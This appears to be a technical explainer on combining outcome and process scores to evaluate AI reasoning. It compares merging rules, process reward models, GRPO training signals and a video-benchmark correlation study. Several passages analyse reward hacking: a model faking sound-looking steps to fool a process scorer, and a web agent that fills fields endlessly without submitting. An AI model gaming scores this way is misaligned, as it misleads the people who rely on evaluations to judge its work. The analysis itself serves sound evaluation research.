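# Combining outcome and process scores for AI reasoning: merging rules, agreement with human judgement, and gaming

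## Outcome scores, process scores and the rules that merge them

A language model that solves a mathematics problem usually writes out a series of steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, and then gives an answer. The outcome score measures whether the final answer is right, and it is often only 0 or 1. For tasks without a final answer, such as booking a flight on a website, it measures whether the end state is right. The process score measures the quality of the steps that led to the outcome. People who rank models, choose between a model's answers or train a new model generally want one number per solution, so they often use a formula, called the merging rule, to compute a combined score from the two.

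The first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback was DeepMind's *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). It found that training on final answers alone gave about as many right answers as training on worked steps, but that sound steps required feedback on the steps, or a learned model that imitated such feedback. Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) released about 800,000 human labels on single steps. Its step-trained scoring model was clearly better than an outcome-trained one at picking out correct solutions to harder problems.

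### Four ways a solution can turn out

Take a small problem: Anna buys 2 notebooks at 2 dollars each and pays with a 10-dollar note. How much change does she get?

| Case | Steps | Answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sound steps | Cost is 2 × 2 = 4. Change is 10 − 4 = 6. | 6 |
| Right answer, flawed steps | Add the number of notebooks to the price: 2 + 2 = 4. Change is 10 − 4 = 6. | 6 |
| Sound steps, slip at the end | Cost is 2 × 2 = 4. Change is 10 − 4 = 6. | 9 |
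| Both wrong | Cost is 2 × 2 = 4. Add it to the note: 10 + 4 = 14. | 14 |

A program that checks only the answer gives the first two solutions the same score, even though the flawed one's method would give a wrong answer if Anna bought 3 notebooks. A program that checked only the arithmetic would also pass the flawed solution, because every sum in it is correct. Finding the flaw requires checking why the solver added those two numbers.

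A solution can have correct steps and a wrong final answer only if the evaluator treats the written answer as separate from the steps. Uesato and colleagues count the answer as the last step, so under their convention a solution with a wrong answer always has a wrong step.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three frontier models and labelled the answer and the steps separately. Of the solutions with a right answer, 130 had no error and 24, or about one in six, had an error in the reasoning. The other 83 solutions had a wrong answer, and all of them contained a reasoning error, so there were no slip cases.

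Of the solutions with an error, 22% still ended in the right answer. The same figure in *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning over a supplied text, is 49.5%. Part of the gap probably comes from what counts as a flaw. *GRACE* looks for unfaithful steps. In one of its examples, the model uses a fact from memory instead of the text, which can be unfaithful even if the fact is true. In the other, the model makes an error, notices it and corrects it, but the bad steps remain in the written reasoning. Before merging the scores, the evaluator has to decide whether a corrected error should lower the process score.

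### Where the scores come from

The outcome score is usually easier to produce than the process score. A verifier, which is a program or model that checks whether the final answer is right, compares the answer with an answer key. For code, it runs tests. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the share of tests passed as a reward, which makes the outcome score a fraction instead of 0 or 1.

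Reasoning steps rarely come with an answer key, so the most direct way to get a process score is to have a person mark the steps. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first step with a major mistake, meaning false information or a move that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. They labelled all the steps before it correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. Lightman and colleagues had annotators mark each step positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label let them postpone deciding how to treat ambiguous steps.

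A cheaper method is to compare intermediate results with a reference solution. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, do this for grade-school problems, using the share of steps whose calculation matches the reference as the process score. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, use a similar match for problems with images. They acknowledge that a valid solution by another route can lose marks.

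*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a process reward model (PRM) as a model trained to score each step of a solution, typically between 0 and 1. A footnote in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes PRMs that estimate whether a step is correct from those that estimate whether the solution so far will eventually reach the right answer. A false step from which the solver reliably recovers would get a low score from the first kind and a high score from the second. Merging a score of the second kind with an outcome score also counts much the same thing twice. Both kinds learn from imperfect labels, so, as *VeriGate* (2026) warns, a model in training can exploit the scorers' flaws without reasoning any better.

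The last common source of process scores is a general language model prompted to act as a judge. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) prints such a prompt in full. It tells the judge to find the earliest flawed step, even when the final answer is correct, and counts random guessing, skipped steps, errors of logic or arithmetic, and misused theorems as flaws. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) prompts the judge to answer "1" for correct or "0" for incorrect. The score is the judge's probability of answering "1" divided by its combined probability of answering "1" or "0". That paper also uses judges for the outcome, so its outcome score is an estimate of whether the answer is correct and can be wrong in ways that a comparison with an answer key cannot.

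### Two calculations that are easy to confuse

A PRM or a judge scores each step, but a merging rule needs one score for the whole process. Step aggregation first combines the step scores into a process score, which the merging rule then combines with the outcome score. The two operations are easily confused because both can be a mean, a minimum or a product.

Suppose a solution has a right answer and three steps with scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The mean of the steps is 0.7, the minimum is 0.3 and the product is about 0.24. Merging each of these with an outcome score of 1 by a plain average gives combined scores of 0.85, 0.65 and 0.62. These differ only because the step scores were aggregated differently.

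Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores and interpret the product as the probability that every step is correct. They note that this slightly disfavours longer solutions. Taking the minimum step score instead did almost as well in their tests, solving 77.6% of problems against 78.2% for the product. They tested only ways of combining step scores, so this result is not evidence on whether to take the minimum of a process score and an outcome score. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* first aggregates the step scores into a process score, then takes an equal-weight average of the process and outcome scores.

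### The merging rules

Write o for the outcome score and p for the process score, both from 0 to 1, and C for the combined score. Where a rule has weights, α is the weight on the outcome and 1 − α the weight on the process. The table applies each rule, with equal weights (α = 0.5), to three solutions. Solution A has o = 1 and p = 0.2, a right answer with poor steps. Solution B is middling on both, with o = 0.55 and p = 0.55. Solution D has o = 0.9 and p = 0.35. (The outcome scores here are fractions, as they would be from a set of tests or a judge.)

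| Merging rule | Formula for C | A | B | D | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted arithmetic mean | αo + (1 − α)p | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.625 | D, A, B |
| Weighted geometric mean | o^α · p^(1 − α) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.56 | D, B, A |
| Product | o · p | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.32 | D, B, A |
| Minimum | the smaller of o and p | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.35 | B, D, A |
| Gate | p if o is at least 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.35 | D, A, B |

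The same three pairs of scores give three different orders, depending on the rule. The product and the equal-weight geometric mean always give the same order, since the product is the square of that mean. The rules differ mainly in compensation, the degree to which a high score on one part can make up for a low score on the other. The arithmetic mean allows a lot of compensation, so it ranks A second despite its low process score.

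The gate needs the most care because its result depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 moves B from last place to first. A gate can also run the other way, so that the outcome counts only if the process passes. When o can only be 0 or 1, the gate on the outcome, the product and the minimum all give p for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so authors use the names loosely.

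Versions of most of these rules are in use. Palandye and colleagues train a small model on the weighted arithmetic mean, with process weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a weighted geometric mean of four components, and justifies it with a case where one component is zero but the arithmetic mean is still about 0.68. In *WorldReasonBench*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) score video generators by asking questions about the videos. Their main score is (overall accuracy)^0.8 × (accuracy on questions about change and cause)^0.2. This has the form of a geometric mean, but overall accuracy already includes those questions, so process counts for more than the 0.2 suggests.

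In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiply a verifier's 0 or 1 by a learned score. Their learned score measures how human-like the output looks, not the quality of its steps, but the arithmetic is the same for a process score. They point out that the product needs no weight to balance the learned score against correctness, because the learned score has an effect only when the output is correct.

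Li and colleagues describe a gate with extra terms. A response earns 0.10 for correct format and 0.25 for a right answer. It can earn up to 0.75 more for matching steps, but only if the answer is right, and this part increases by 15% if the last step agrees with the stated answer. A well-formatted wrong answer therefore gets 0.10 however good its steps are, and a well-formatted right answer gets between 0.35 and about 1.21.

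### Comparing, selecting and training with a combined score

Researchers often test a merging rule against human judgement by comparing how each ranks the same items. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference d between an item's two ranks. With n items and no ties, the coefficient is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. In the example above, the arithmetic mean has a rank correlation of 0.5 with the geometric mean and −0.5 with the minimum, though three items give only a very coarse measure. Wu and colleagues use this coefficient to check automatic scores against human raters' preferences.

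Two people marking the same solutions will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. Yeadon and colleagues compared labels from physicists with labels from a debate between language models. The two sets agreed far more often on whether an answer was right than on where the reasoning first failed. Where both named a faulty step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, against 15.1% for steps picked at random. The formula then gives about 0.43, on a scale where 0 is luck and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure is similar to kappa but not strictly the same, because kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each marker uses each label. The uncertainty about where reasoning fails carries over into a process score, whichever rule merges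 it with the outcome score.

Best-of-N selection uses a score without any training. The system samples N solutions to one problem and keeps the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues sampled up to 1,860 solutions per problem and graded the chosen one on its final answer. If A, B and D were three candidates for the same problem, either mean would keep D and the minimum would keep B.

In reinforcement learning, the score becomes a reward, and training makes high-scoring solutions more likely. Much of the recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of solutions to the same problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO calculates each solution's advantage by subtracting the group's mean score from the solution's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes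 solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The merging rule can change the sign of a solution's advantage. In a group of A, B and D, solution A has an advantage of about +0.27 under the arithmetic mean and −1.41 under the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean would therefore train the model slightly towards right answers with poor steps, while the geometric mean would train it firmly away from them. A group in which every solution has the same score gives no training signal, and Li and colleagues, who sample eight solutions per problem, drop such groups from the update. With a 0-or-1 outcome score alone, this happens whenever all eight solutions are right or all eight are wrong, which is a large part of the appeal of adding a process score.

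The added score also gives the model something new to exploit. Gaming a score means raising it without improving what it is meant to measure, and researchers call this reward hacking when it happens in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an example from agents that operate websites. When each step earns its own reward, the agent learns to keep filling in form fields and never submits the form.

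## What the mathematics says about each merging rule

### How far one part can make up for another

The arithmetic mean lets high scores compensate for a score of 0, but the geometric mean and the minimum do not. If a solution has three scores of 0.9 and one of 0, its arithmetic mean is 2.7 / 4 = 0.675. Its geometric mean is the fourth root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0, which is 0, and its minimum is also 0. Raising the three good scores to 1 lifts the arithmetic mean to 0.75 and leaves the other two results at 0.

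*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* uses this case to argue for the geometric mean, and then tries to derive the rule from first principles. The paper proposes the Reasoning-Answer Faithfulness Score (RAFS), which runs from 0 to 100 and needs no answer key. Its four parts are the validity of the steps, the support they give the answer, the agreement among repeated samples and the stability of the reasoning across those samples. Write f for the combined score and s₁ to s₄ for the parts. The derivation assumes that:

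1. f is continuous, so it never jumps.
2. f never falls when a part rises (monotonicity).
3. f goes to 0 when any part goes to 0 (the zero boundary).
4. A 1% rise in part m always raises f by the same percentage, wₘ (constant relative sensitivity).

In symbols, the fourth assumption is ∂log f / ∂log sₘ = wₘ. Integrating it gives log f = Σ wₘ log sₘ + c. Since f must equal 1 when every part is 1, c = 0. Taking exponentials then gives f = s₁^w₁ · s₂^w₂ · s₃^w₃ · s₄^w₄, the weighted geometric mean.

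The algebra is right, but the derivation depends entirely on the fourth assumption, constant relative sensitivity, which is the geometric mean written as a differential equation. With positive weights, the first three assumptions follow from it. The zero boundary alone does not single out the geometric mean, because the minimum and the harmonic mean, 2op / (o + p), also satisfy the first three assumptions. Even all four assumptions allow the product, which has constant relative sensitivity with every weight equal to 1. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 excludes the product and ensures that a solution with 0.5 on every part gets 0.5 overall.

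Constant relative sensitivity is also hard to defend for scores from a judge. It means that a rise in the process score from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the merged score by the same percentage as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8, but few judges could reliably tell 0.01 from 0.02.

The zero boundary makes sense only if every part is necessary. It suits someone who wants only right answers reached by sound steps. The arithmetic mean is more natural for a teacher who gives part marks for a good method with a slip at the end, because that teacher doesn't treat every part as necessary.

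In practice, a part at 0 does not force the RAFS total to 0, because the formula adds a small constant, ε, to each part before taking the logarithm. The smaller ε is, the stricter the rule. With equal weights and the scores above, RAFS is about 29 out of 100 if ε is 0.01, 9 if it is 0.0001 and 3 if it is 0.000001.

No data support any of this yet. The paper describes a planned study in which annotators would label 2,400 solutions and the researchers would compare geometric, arithmetic, minimum and learned rules. Its results table has the word "planned" in place of numbers.

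### Multiplication as a logical "and"

A better argument for multiplying comes from probability. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) combines reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score outputs for properties such as helpfulness. Raw rewards have no upper or lower limit. Wang and colleagues call an output good on a property if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. The logistic function σ turns the gap between the two rewards into the probability of that preference. The combined score is the log of the product of these probabilities, Σ log σ(rᵢ − rᵢʳᵉᶠ), where rᵢ is the output's reward on property i and rᵢʳᵉᶠ is the reference's.

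A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. If the judgements on the different properties are independent, the sum is the log-probability that the output is good on all of them.

Their worked example compares an answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.9 to one with 0.45 and 0.99. Raw rewards are log-odds, so the two answers tie at 4.39 when their rewards are added (2.20 + 2.20 and −0.20 + 4.60, allowing for rounding). Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 and 0.45, which favours the balanced answer by a factor of about 1.8. Averaging them gives 0.90 and 0.72, which also favours the balanced answer. The tie arises because, on the log-odds scale, going from 0.9 to 0.99 counts for as much as going from 0.45 to 0.9. Averaging a scorer's raw outputs can therefore let a high score offset a low one far more than averaging scores between 0 and 1 does.

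Wang and colleagues tested the rule by aligning a small language model to be helpful and harmless. They compared the rule with a weighted sum of raw rewards, using the best of nine weights. Their rule produced more outputs that beat the starting model's median on both properties, in best-of-N selection and in reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that the rule works as designed, but it doesn't show whether evaluators should require success on both properties, because the measure of success already requires both. They also found no clear meaning for weights in the sum. The reference answer balances the properties instead, because a lower-scoring reference for one property makes it easier to satisfy and shifts the pressure to the other.

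The independence assumption is doubtful for outcome and process scores. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.8 that the answer is right and 0.8 that every step is sound. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is the product, 0.64. But if sound steps guarantee a right answer, the chance of both is just the chance that the steps are sound, which is 0.8, the minimum. The physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled look like the second case, since every wrong answer came with a reasoning error. When a verifier gives the outcome as a certain 0 or 1, o · p is exact whether or not the two are independent.

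### Where an extra point pays most

A rule's partial derivatives give the increase in the combined score per unit increase in the outcome or process score. The last two columns below show the formulas' values for solution D from the previous section (o = 0.9, p = 0.35), with equal weights.

| Merging rule | Gain per unit of o | Gain per unit of p | At D, from o | At D, from p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
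| Arithmetic mean | α | 1 − α | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean | αC / o | (1 − α)C / p | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Product | p | o | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 1 if o is smaller, else 0 | 1 if p is smaller, else 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gate (o at least 0.6) | 0, with a jump of p at the threshold | 1 if open, else 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every rule except the arithmetic mean favours improving D's weaker part. The gate does so only because D's outcome score already meets the 0.6 threshold. If D's scores were swapped, so that o = 0.35 and p = 0.9, no improvement to either part would raise the merged score until the outcome score reached 0.6.

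A model in training responds to gain per unit of effort, and the outcome and process scores rarely take the same effort to raise. Suppose a model starts at 0 on both and has ten units of effort, each of which raises the outcome score by 0.05 or the process score by 0.10. Under the equal-weight arithmetic mean, the best plan is to put all ten units into the process score, which is easier to raise. This gives o = 0, p = 1 and C = 0.5, which is a wrong answer with perfect-looking steps. Under the geometric mean or the product, the best plan is five units on each, which gives o = 0.25 and p = 0.5. Under the minimum, the best plan puts most of the effort into the outcome score, which is harder to raise, with about 6.7 units on the outcome and 3.3 on the process bringing both scores to 0.33.

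### The Human Development Index

Economists have had the same argument about the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes. The index combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In 2010 UNDP replaced the arithmetic mean of the three with the geometric mean, so that strength in one would no longer fully make up for weakness in another. Francisco Rodríguez defended the change in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, arguing that the less you have of something, the more you gain by improving it.

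Martin Ravallion of the World Bank objected to the trade-offs in the new formula. In *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), he calculated that it implied a value of 0.51 dollars for an extra year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe and 8,800 dollars in Qatar. The change of mean alone also lowered the scores of countries that already scored low, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The journal version, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), adds that the index now implied a value for extra schooling many times its economic return.

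Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, traces the problem to the derivatives of the geometric mean. The gain from a longer life is multiplied by the cube root of the income score, so it is small when income is very low. Zimbabwe's income score was about 0.01, and Anand repeats Ravallion's calculation that the country would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch the next-lowest country. Anand also gives the example of a country with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0. Raising the first score to 0.8 lifts the arithmetic mean from 0.3 to 0.4 but leaves the geometric mean at 0, although UNDP had said that the new formula would not let changes in any dimension go unnoticed.

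How far Anand's objection applies to AI reasoning depends on what the score is for. The objection rests on the moral premise that a year of life should count equally everywhere, and no such premise applies to good steps towards a wrong answer. Someone who needs the answer may be content to value those steps at almost nothing. But the objection does matter for a researcher who tracks progress on very hard problems. With an outcome score of 0.01, improving the step score from 0.2 to 1 raises the geometric mean from 0.04 to 0.10, so a large advance in reasoning would barely change the combined score.

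Ravallion agreed that the old index allowed too much compensation, and preferred a formula by the economist Satya Chakravarty that still adds the parts but gives each one diminishing returns. A rule can rank things well even if its derivatives, which determine its trade-offs, look bad. The abstract of *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* reports that Chakravarty's formula has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI, but that the HDI gives more sensible rankings.

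UNDP still uses the geometric mean, but not at every level of its index. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), the education score is an arithmetic mean of two schooling measures, because UNDP accepts full substitution between them. Benin's schooling scores of 0.578 and 0.213 have an arithmetic mean of 0.396, while their geometric mean would be 0.351. An evaluator of reasoning can likewise let strong steps offset weak ones, but limit how much the step and answer scores can offset each other.

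### What a faked process score gains

Suppose a model learns to write steps that look sound to the scorer, raising its process score from 0.2 to 1 without reasoning any better. How much its combined score rises depends on the merging rule and the outcome score.

| Merging rule (equal weights) | Poor outcome, o = 0.2 | Right answer, o = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.20 to 0.60, gain 0.40 | 0.60 to 1, gain 0.40 |
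| Geometric mean | 0.20 to 0.45, gain 0.25 | 0.45 to 1, gain 0.55 |
| Product | 0.04 to 0.20, gain 0.16 | 0.20 to 1, gain 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.20 to 0.20, gain 0 | 0.20 to 1, gain 0.80 |
| Gate (o at least 0.6) | 0 to 0, gain 0 | 0.20 to 1, gain 0.80 |

Strict rules, such as the geometric mean and the minimum, protect well against polished wrong answers, but they also give the largest reward for disguising bad reasoning behind a right answer. Under the arithmetic mean, better-looking reasoning raises the merged score by 0.40 in both cases. The gain under the geometric mean exceeds this once the outcome score passes about 0.52, and the gain under the minimum does so above 0.6.

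No merging rule avoids this problem. Any rule that gives a perfect solution a score of 1 gives a lower score to a right answer with visibly bad steps, and the difference is both the penalty for those steps and the reward for hiding them. Weighting the outcome more heavily reduces both equally. At α = 0.8, both fall to 0.16 under the arithmetic mean and 0.28 under the geometric mean. Protection against hidden bad steps has to come from a process scorer that is hard to fool.

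The RAFS proposal includes some defences of that kind. It covers the case of a model that pads its reasoning with repeated claims, so that editing any one seems to have no effect on the answer. The scorer would merge duplicate claims, hide which kind of edit it will try, and give no score when too few edits are usable. According to the paper, these measures would not make the score impossible to game.

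### When the outcome can only be right or wrong

When the verifier returns only 0 or 1, the product, the minimum and the gate all give the same score, and the equal-weight geometric mean gives the square root of that score. All four therefore rank individual solutions in the same order, with right answers first, sorted by process score, and all wrong answers tied at the bottom.

The arithmetic mean gives a right answer a score of α + (1 − α)p and a wrong one (1 − α)p. Like the other rules, it ranks right answers by process score, but it also ranks wrong answers this way. A wrong answer beats a right one when its process score is higher by more than α / (1 − α). Process scores cannot differ by more than 1, so this can happen only if α is below 0.5. Palandye and colleagues' heaviest process weight is 0.9, which means α = 0.1, so a wrong answer wins if its process score is higher by more than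 about 0.11. For example, a wrong answer with p = 0.7 scores 0.63, while a right answer with p = 0.5 scores 0.55.

How a merging rule ranks wrong answers matters a great deal in GRPO, which compares each solution with the others in its group. Suppose a group has four wrong answers with process scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. Under the product, minimum, geometric mean or gate, all four score 0 and the group gives no training signal. Under the equal-weight arithmetic mean, they score 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.45, and their advantages are −1.18, −0.51, +0.17 and +1.52. Training then strongly reinforces the wrong answer with the highest process score.

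Lowering the process weight does not help when a group has no right answers. With α = 0.99, the four scores shrink almost to zero, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which shrinks in the same proportion, so the advantages are unchanged. The process score therefore supplies the whole reward in such a group, even at a weight of 0.01, where a designer might reasonably expect it to act only as a tie-breaker.

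Mixed groups have a milder version of the problem. Consider a group with one right answer at p = 0.2 and three wrong ones at p = 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. At α = 0.5, the right answer still has the highest advantage, +1.27, but the wrong answer with p = 0.9 gets +0.54, so training reinforces it too. Under the product, the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58.

A signal from groups in which every answer is wrong can help or harm, depending on the process scorer. When the model never solves a problem, it can learn only from the steps, and accurate step scores could lead it towards a first success. But if the model can fool the scorer, faking good steps is easiest in these groups, because there is no right answer to outscore the faked steps.

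### Averaging before or after merging

Ranking models also requires averaging over many problems, and the result can depend on whether merging comes before or after averaging. Suppose a model has an outcome score of 1 and a process score of 0 on half its problems, meaning right answers with worthless steps, and the reverse on the other half. Its average outcome and process scores are both 0.5, and the geometric mean of those averages is 0.5. If the geometric mean is applied to each problem first, every problem gets 0, so the average is 0.

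A second model that scores (1, 1) on half the problems and (0, 0) on the rest has the same two averages, so the first method also gives it 0.5. The second method gives it 0.5 too, which is what one would want. The geometric mean of the averages cannot distinguish a model whose right answers always come with sound reasoning from one whose right answers never do, and neither can the minimum of the averages. The arithmetic mean gives both models 0.5 whether the scores are merged before or after averaging, because it does not depend on which outcome score is paired with which process score.

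For the product, the gap equals the covariance of o and p, because the average of o · p is the average of o times the average of p, plus that covariance. The covariance measures how much good answers and good steps tend to occur together. It is −0.25 for the first model and +0.25 for the second, and averaging o and p before multiplying them leaves it out.

In real data, the gap between merging the averages and merging case by case can be much smaller. In Yeadon and colleagues' physics data, the average outcome score is 0.65, and the average process score is 0.55 when error-free reasoning counts as 1 and anything else as 0. The geometric mean of these two averages is 0.60. Merging case by case gives an average of 0.55, because every error-free solution also had a right answer.

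Sabina Alkire and James Foster faced the same choice when designing an inequality-adjusted HDI. Anand reports that they compared averaging within each dimension first with computing a score for each person first, found that the results differ, and concluded that "one way must be chosen". They averaged within dimensions because they lacked data on individuals. UNDP still says the index's main disadvantage is that it cannot show when the same people are deprived in several ways at once. Evaluators of language models normally have both scores for every solution, so missing data does not force them to average first. Some benchmarks still average first, including the one by Wu and colleagues, whose main score for video generators is built from accuracies already averaged over questions.

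Using a geometric mean across both parts and problems would make the order of averaging irrelevant. However, a model that scored 0 on a single part of a single problem would then score 0 on the whole benchmark.

### Noise and scale

The merging rules also respond differently to errors in the scores. Suppose a solution deserves 0.7 on both parts, and the evaluator measures the outcome exactly but the process with an error of 0.2, up or down with equal chance. The arithmetic mean is then 0.6 or 0.8, which averages to the correct 0.7. The minimum is 0.5 or 0.7, which averages to 0.6, because a downward error lowers it by the full amount and an upward error has no effect. The geometric mean averages 0.693, close to the correct value. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* raises a related objection to the minimum, that one badly calibrated part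 can dominate the result. If a harsh process scorer never went above 0.6, the minimum would equal the process score for every solution with an outcome score above 0.6, and differences between those outcome scores would have no effect.

A different weakness of the arithmetic mean is that its stated weights do not show how much each score affects the ranking. Suppose half the answers are right, which gives the outcome score a standard deviation of 0.5, and a lenient judge puts nearly all process scores between 0.7 and 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With equal weights, the outcome score contributes ten times as much spread as the process score and decides almost every comparison. Equalising the two contributions requires an outcome weight α of about 0.09, but a wrong answer then beats a right one if its process score is more than 0.1 higher.

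Multiplying every process score by the same constant, as a proportionally harsh scorer does, leaves the order under the geometric mean or the product unchanged. Shifting the zero point can change it. For example, a judge's marks from 1 to 5 can be converted by dividing by 5, which turns the lowest mark into 0.2, or by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, which turns it into 0. A right answer (o = 1) with a mark of 1 and a weaker answer (o = 0.4) with a mark of 2 have geometric means of 0.45 and 0.40 under the first conversion, but 0 and 0.32 under the second, so their order reverses. The arithmetic mean ranks the right answer first under both conversions.

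Anand criticises the HDI because its geometric form is extremely sensitive to the lower bound chosen for each dimension. UNDP can defend setting zero for life expectancy at 20 years by pointing out that no country fell below that in the twentieth century. There is no similar evidence for treating a language model's mark of 1 out of 5 as zero.

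## Comparisons with human rankings of whole models

The mathematics shows that merging rules can order the same solutions very differently. We need tests to find out whether they also order whole models differently, and which order people would agree with. Wu and colleagues tested this directly on video generators in *WorldReasonBench*. The benchmark gives a generator a picture and an instruction, such as showing what happens when someone quickly pulls a tablecloth away, and checks whether the video evolves as the real scene would. They compared arithmetic, geometric and minimum merging by how closely each reproduced a human ranking of 11 generators.

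### How the benchmark scores a video

The benchmark has 436 cases, each with five to seven questions whose answers are known in advance. One model takes the video as input and answers from what is visible. A second model compares each answer with the expected one and scores it 1 or 0. The questions come in four types.

| Question type | Share of questions | What it checks | Part it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
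| Factual | 28.4% | Objects and states, such as how the scene ends | Outcome |
| Detail | 24.7% | Colours, counts, text and positions | Outcome |
| Temporal | 19.7% | The order of events | Process |
| Reasoning | 27.1% | Causes and physical mechanisms | Process |

The outcome score is the average of a generator's accuracy on factual and detail questions. The process score is the average of its accuracy on temporal and reasoning questions. Wu and colleagues call this the dynamic score, s_dyn. "Process" here means the events in the video, since there is no written reasoning to check.

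The headline formula from the first section is Acc^0.8 · s_dyn^0.2, where Acc is the share of all questions answered correctly. Wu and colleagues treat Acc as the plain average of the four types, which makes it an equal-weight arithmetic mean of outcome and process, so "accuracy alone" in their comparison is already a combined score. One of their alternatives averages Acc equally with s_dyn, which gives process a weight of 0.75 and outcome a weight of 0.25.

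Each rule can be written in terms of accuracy and r, the process score divided by accuracy. The headline score is Acc · r^0.2, the equal arithmetic mean is Acc · (1 + r) / 2, and the minimum is Acc · r when r is below 1. If every generator had the same r, all the rules would produce the same ranking. In the data, r runs from 0.71 to 0.91 for closed models, which only their makers can run, and from 0.54 to 0.63 for open ones, which anyone can download. The headline score is therefore 2 to 7% lower than accuracy for closed models and 9 to 12% lower for open ones.

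### How the human ranking was made

At least two of fifteen trained annotators marked each video from 1 to 5 on reasoning quality, temporal consistency and visual aesthetics, without knowing which generator had made it. Wu and colleagues merged the three marks with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, then paired videos made for the same case. The video with the higher total won, unless the gap was below 0.1, which counted as a tie. They discarded most of the very lopsided pairs, which left 5,969 pairs from 1,432 videos.

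To turn the pairs into a ranking, they fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each generator a strength θ that best explains its wins and losses. With an extra term for ties, the probability that generator A beats generator B is

e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB + 2ν · e^((θA + θB)/2)),

where ν controls how common ties are and came out at 0.148 for the human pairs. They rescaled the strengths to Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, by computing 1000 + 400θ / ln 10.

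Seedance2.0 came first with 1471 and LTX2.3 last with 587. Some adjacent models are very close, such as Veo3.1-Fast at 1253 and Kling at 1240. In a comparison between these two, the fitted model predicts a 45% chance that Veo wins, a 42% chance that Kling wins and a 13% chance of a tie. The same annotators' average marks, however, put Kling above Veo.

### What the correlations amount to

The first column of numbers below gives the published Spearman correlations with the human ranking. The other two apply the same rank formula separately to the six closed and five open entries, using the published scores. (Two of the closed entries are Sora 2 at different video lengths.)

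| Score used to rank the generators | All 11 | Six closed | Five open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline formula, Acc^0.8 · s_dyn^0.2 | 0.955 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Equal arithmetic mean of Acc and s_dyn | 0.936 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy alone | 0.927 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Equal geometric mean of Acc and s_dyn | 0.918 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Minimum, or process alone | 0.827 | 0.54 | −0.10 |

An arithmetic mean weighted 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on process also reached 0.936. On these figures, the headline formula performs best, the ordinary means perform almost as well, and the minimum performs clearly worst.

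Most of the agreement comes from the easy distinction between closed and open models. Annotators preferred every closed model to every open one, and every score in the table also separates the two groups. A score that separated them but ordered the models within each group at random would have an average correlation of 0.75. The minimum's correlation of 0.827 is not much higher, and its ranking of the open models is unrelated to the annotators' ranking.

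The differences among the other rules come down to a few pairs of neighbours. With 11 models, the correlation is 1 − Σd²/220, where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Σd² is 10 for the headline formula, 14 for the equal arithmetic mean, 16 for accuracy and 18 for the equal geometric mean. Working through the published scores shows which models move:

- Replacing the headline formula with the equal arithmetic mean swaps Wan2.6 and the 12-second Sora 2. Under the headline formula, both score 32.4%.
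- Replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean swaps LongCat-Video and LTX2.3, whose geometric means are about 14.5% and 14.7%.
- Replacing the headline formula with accuracy alone makes two swaps, Kling with Wan2.6 and Wan2.2-14B with LongCat-Video.

These gaps are far smaller than the sampling error. Each generator was scored on the same 80 cases, and when Wu and colleagues resampled those cases 2,000 times, Kling, Wan2.6 and both versions of Sora 2 could each fall anywhere from second to sixth. Wu and colleagues describe the closed models below Seedance2.0 as a tied cluster, so the order of those models can't be used to judge which merging rule is better.

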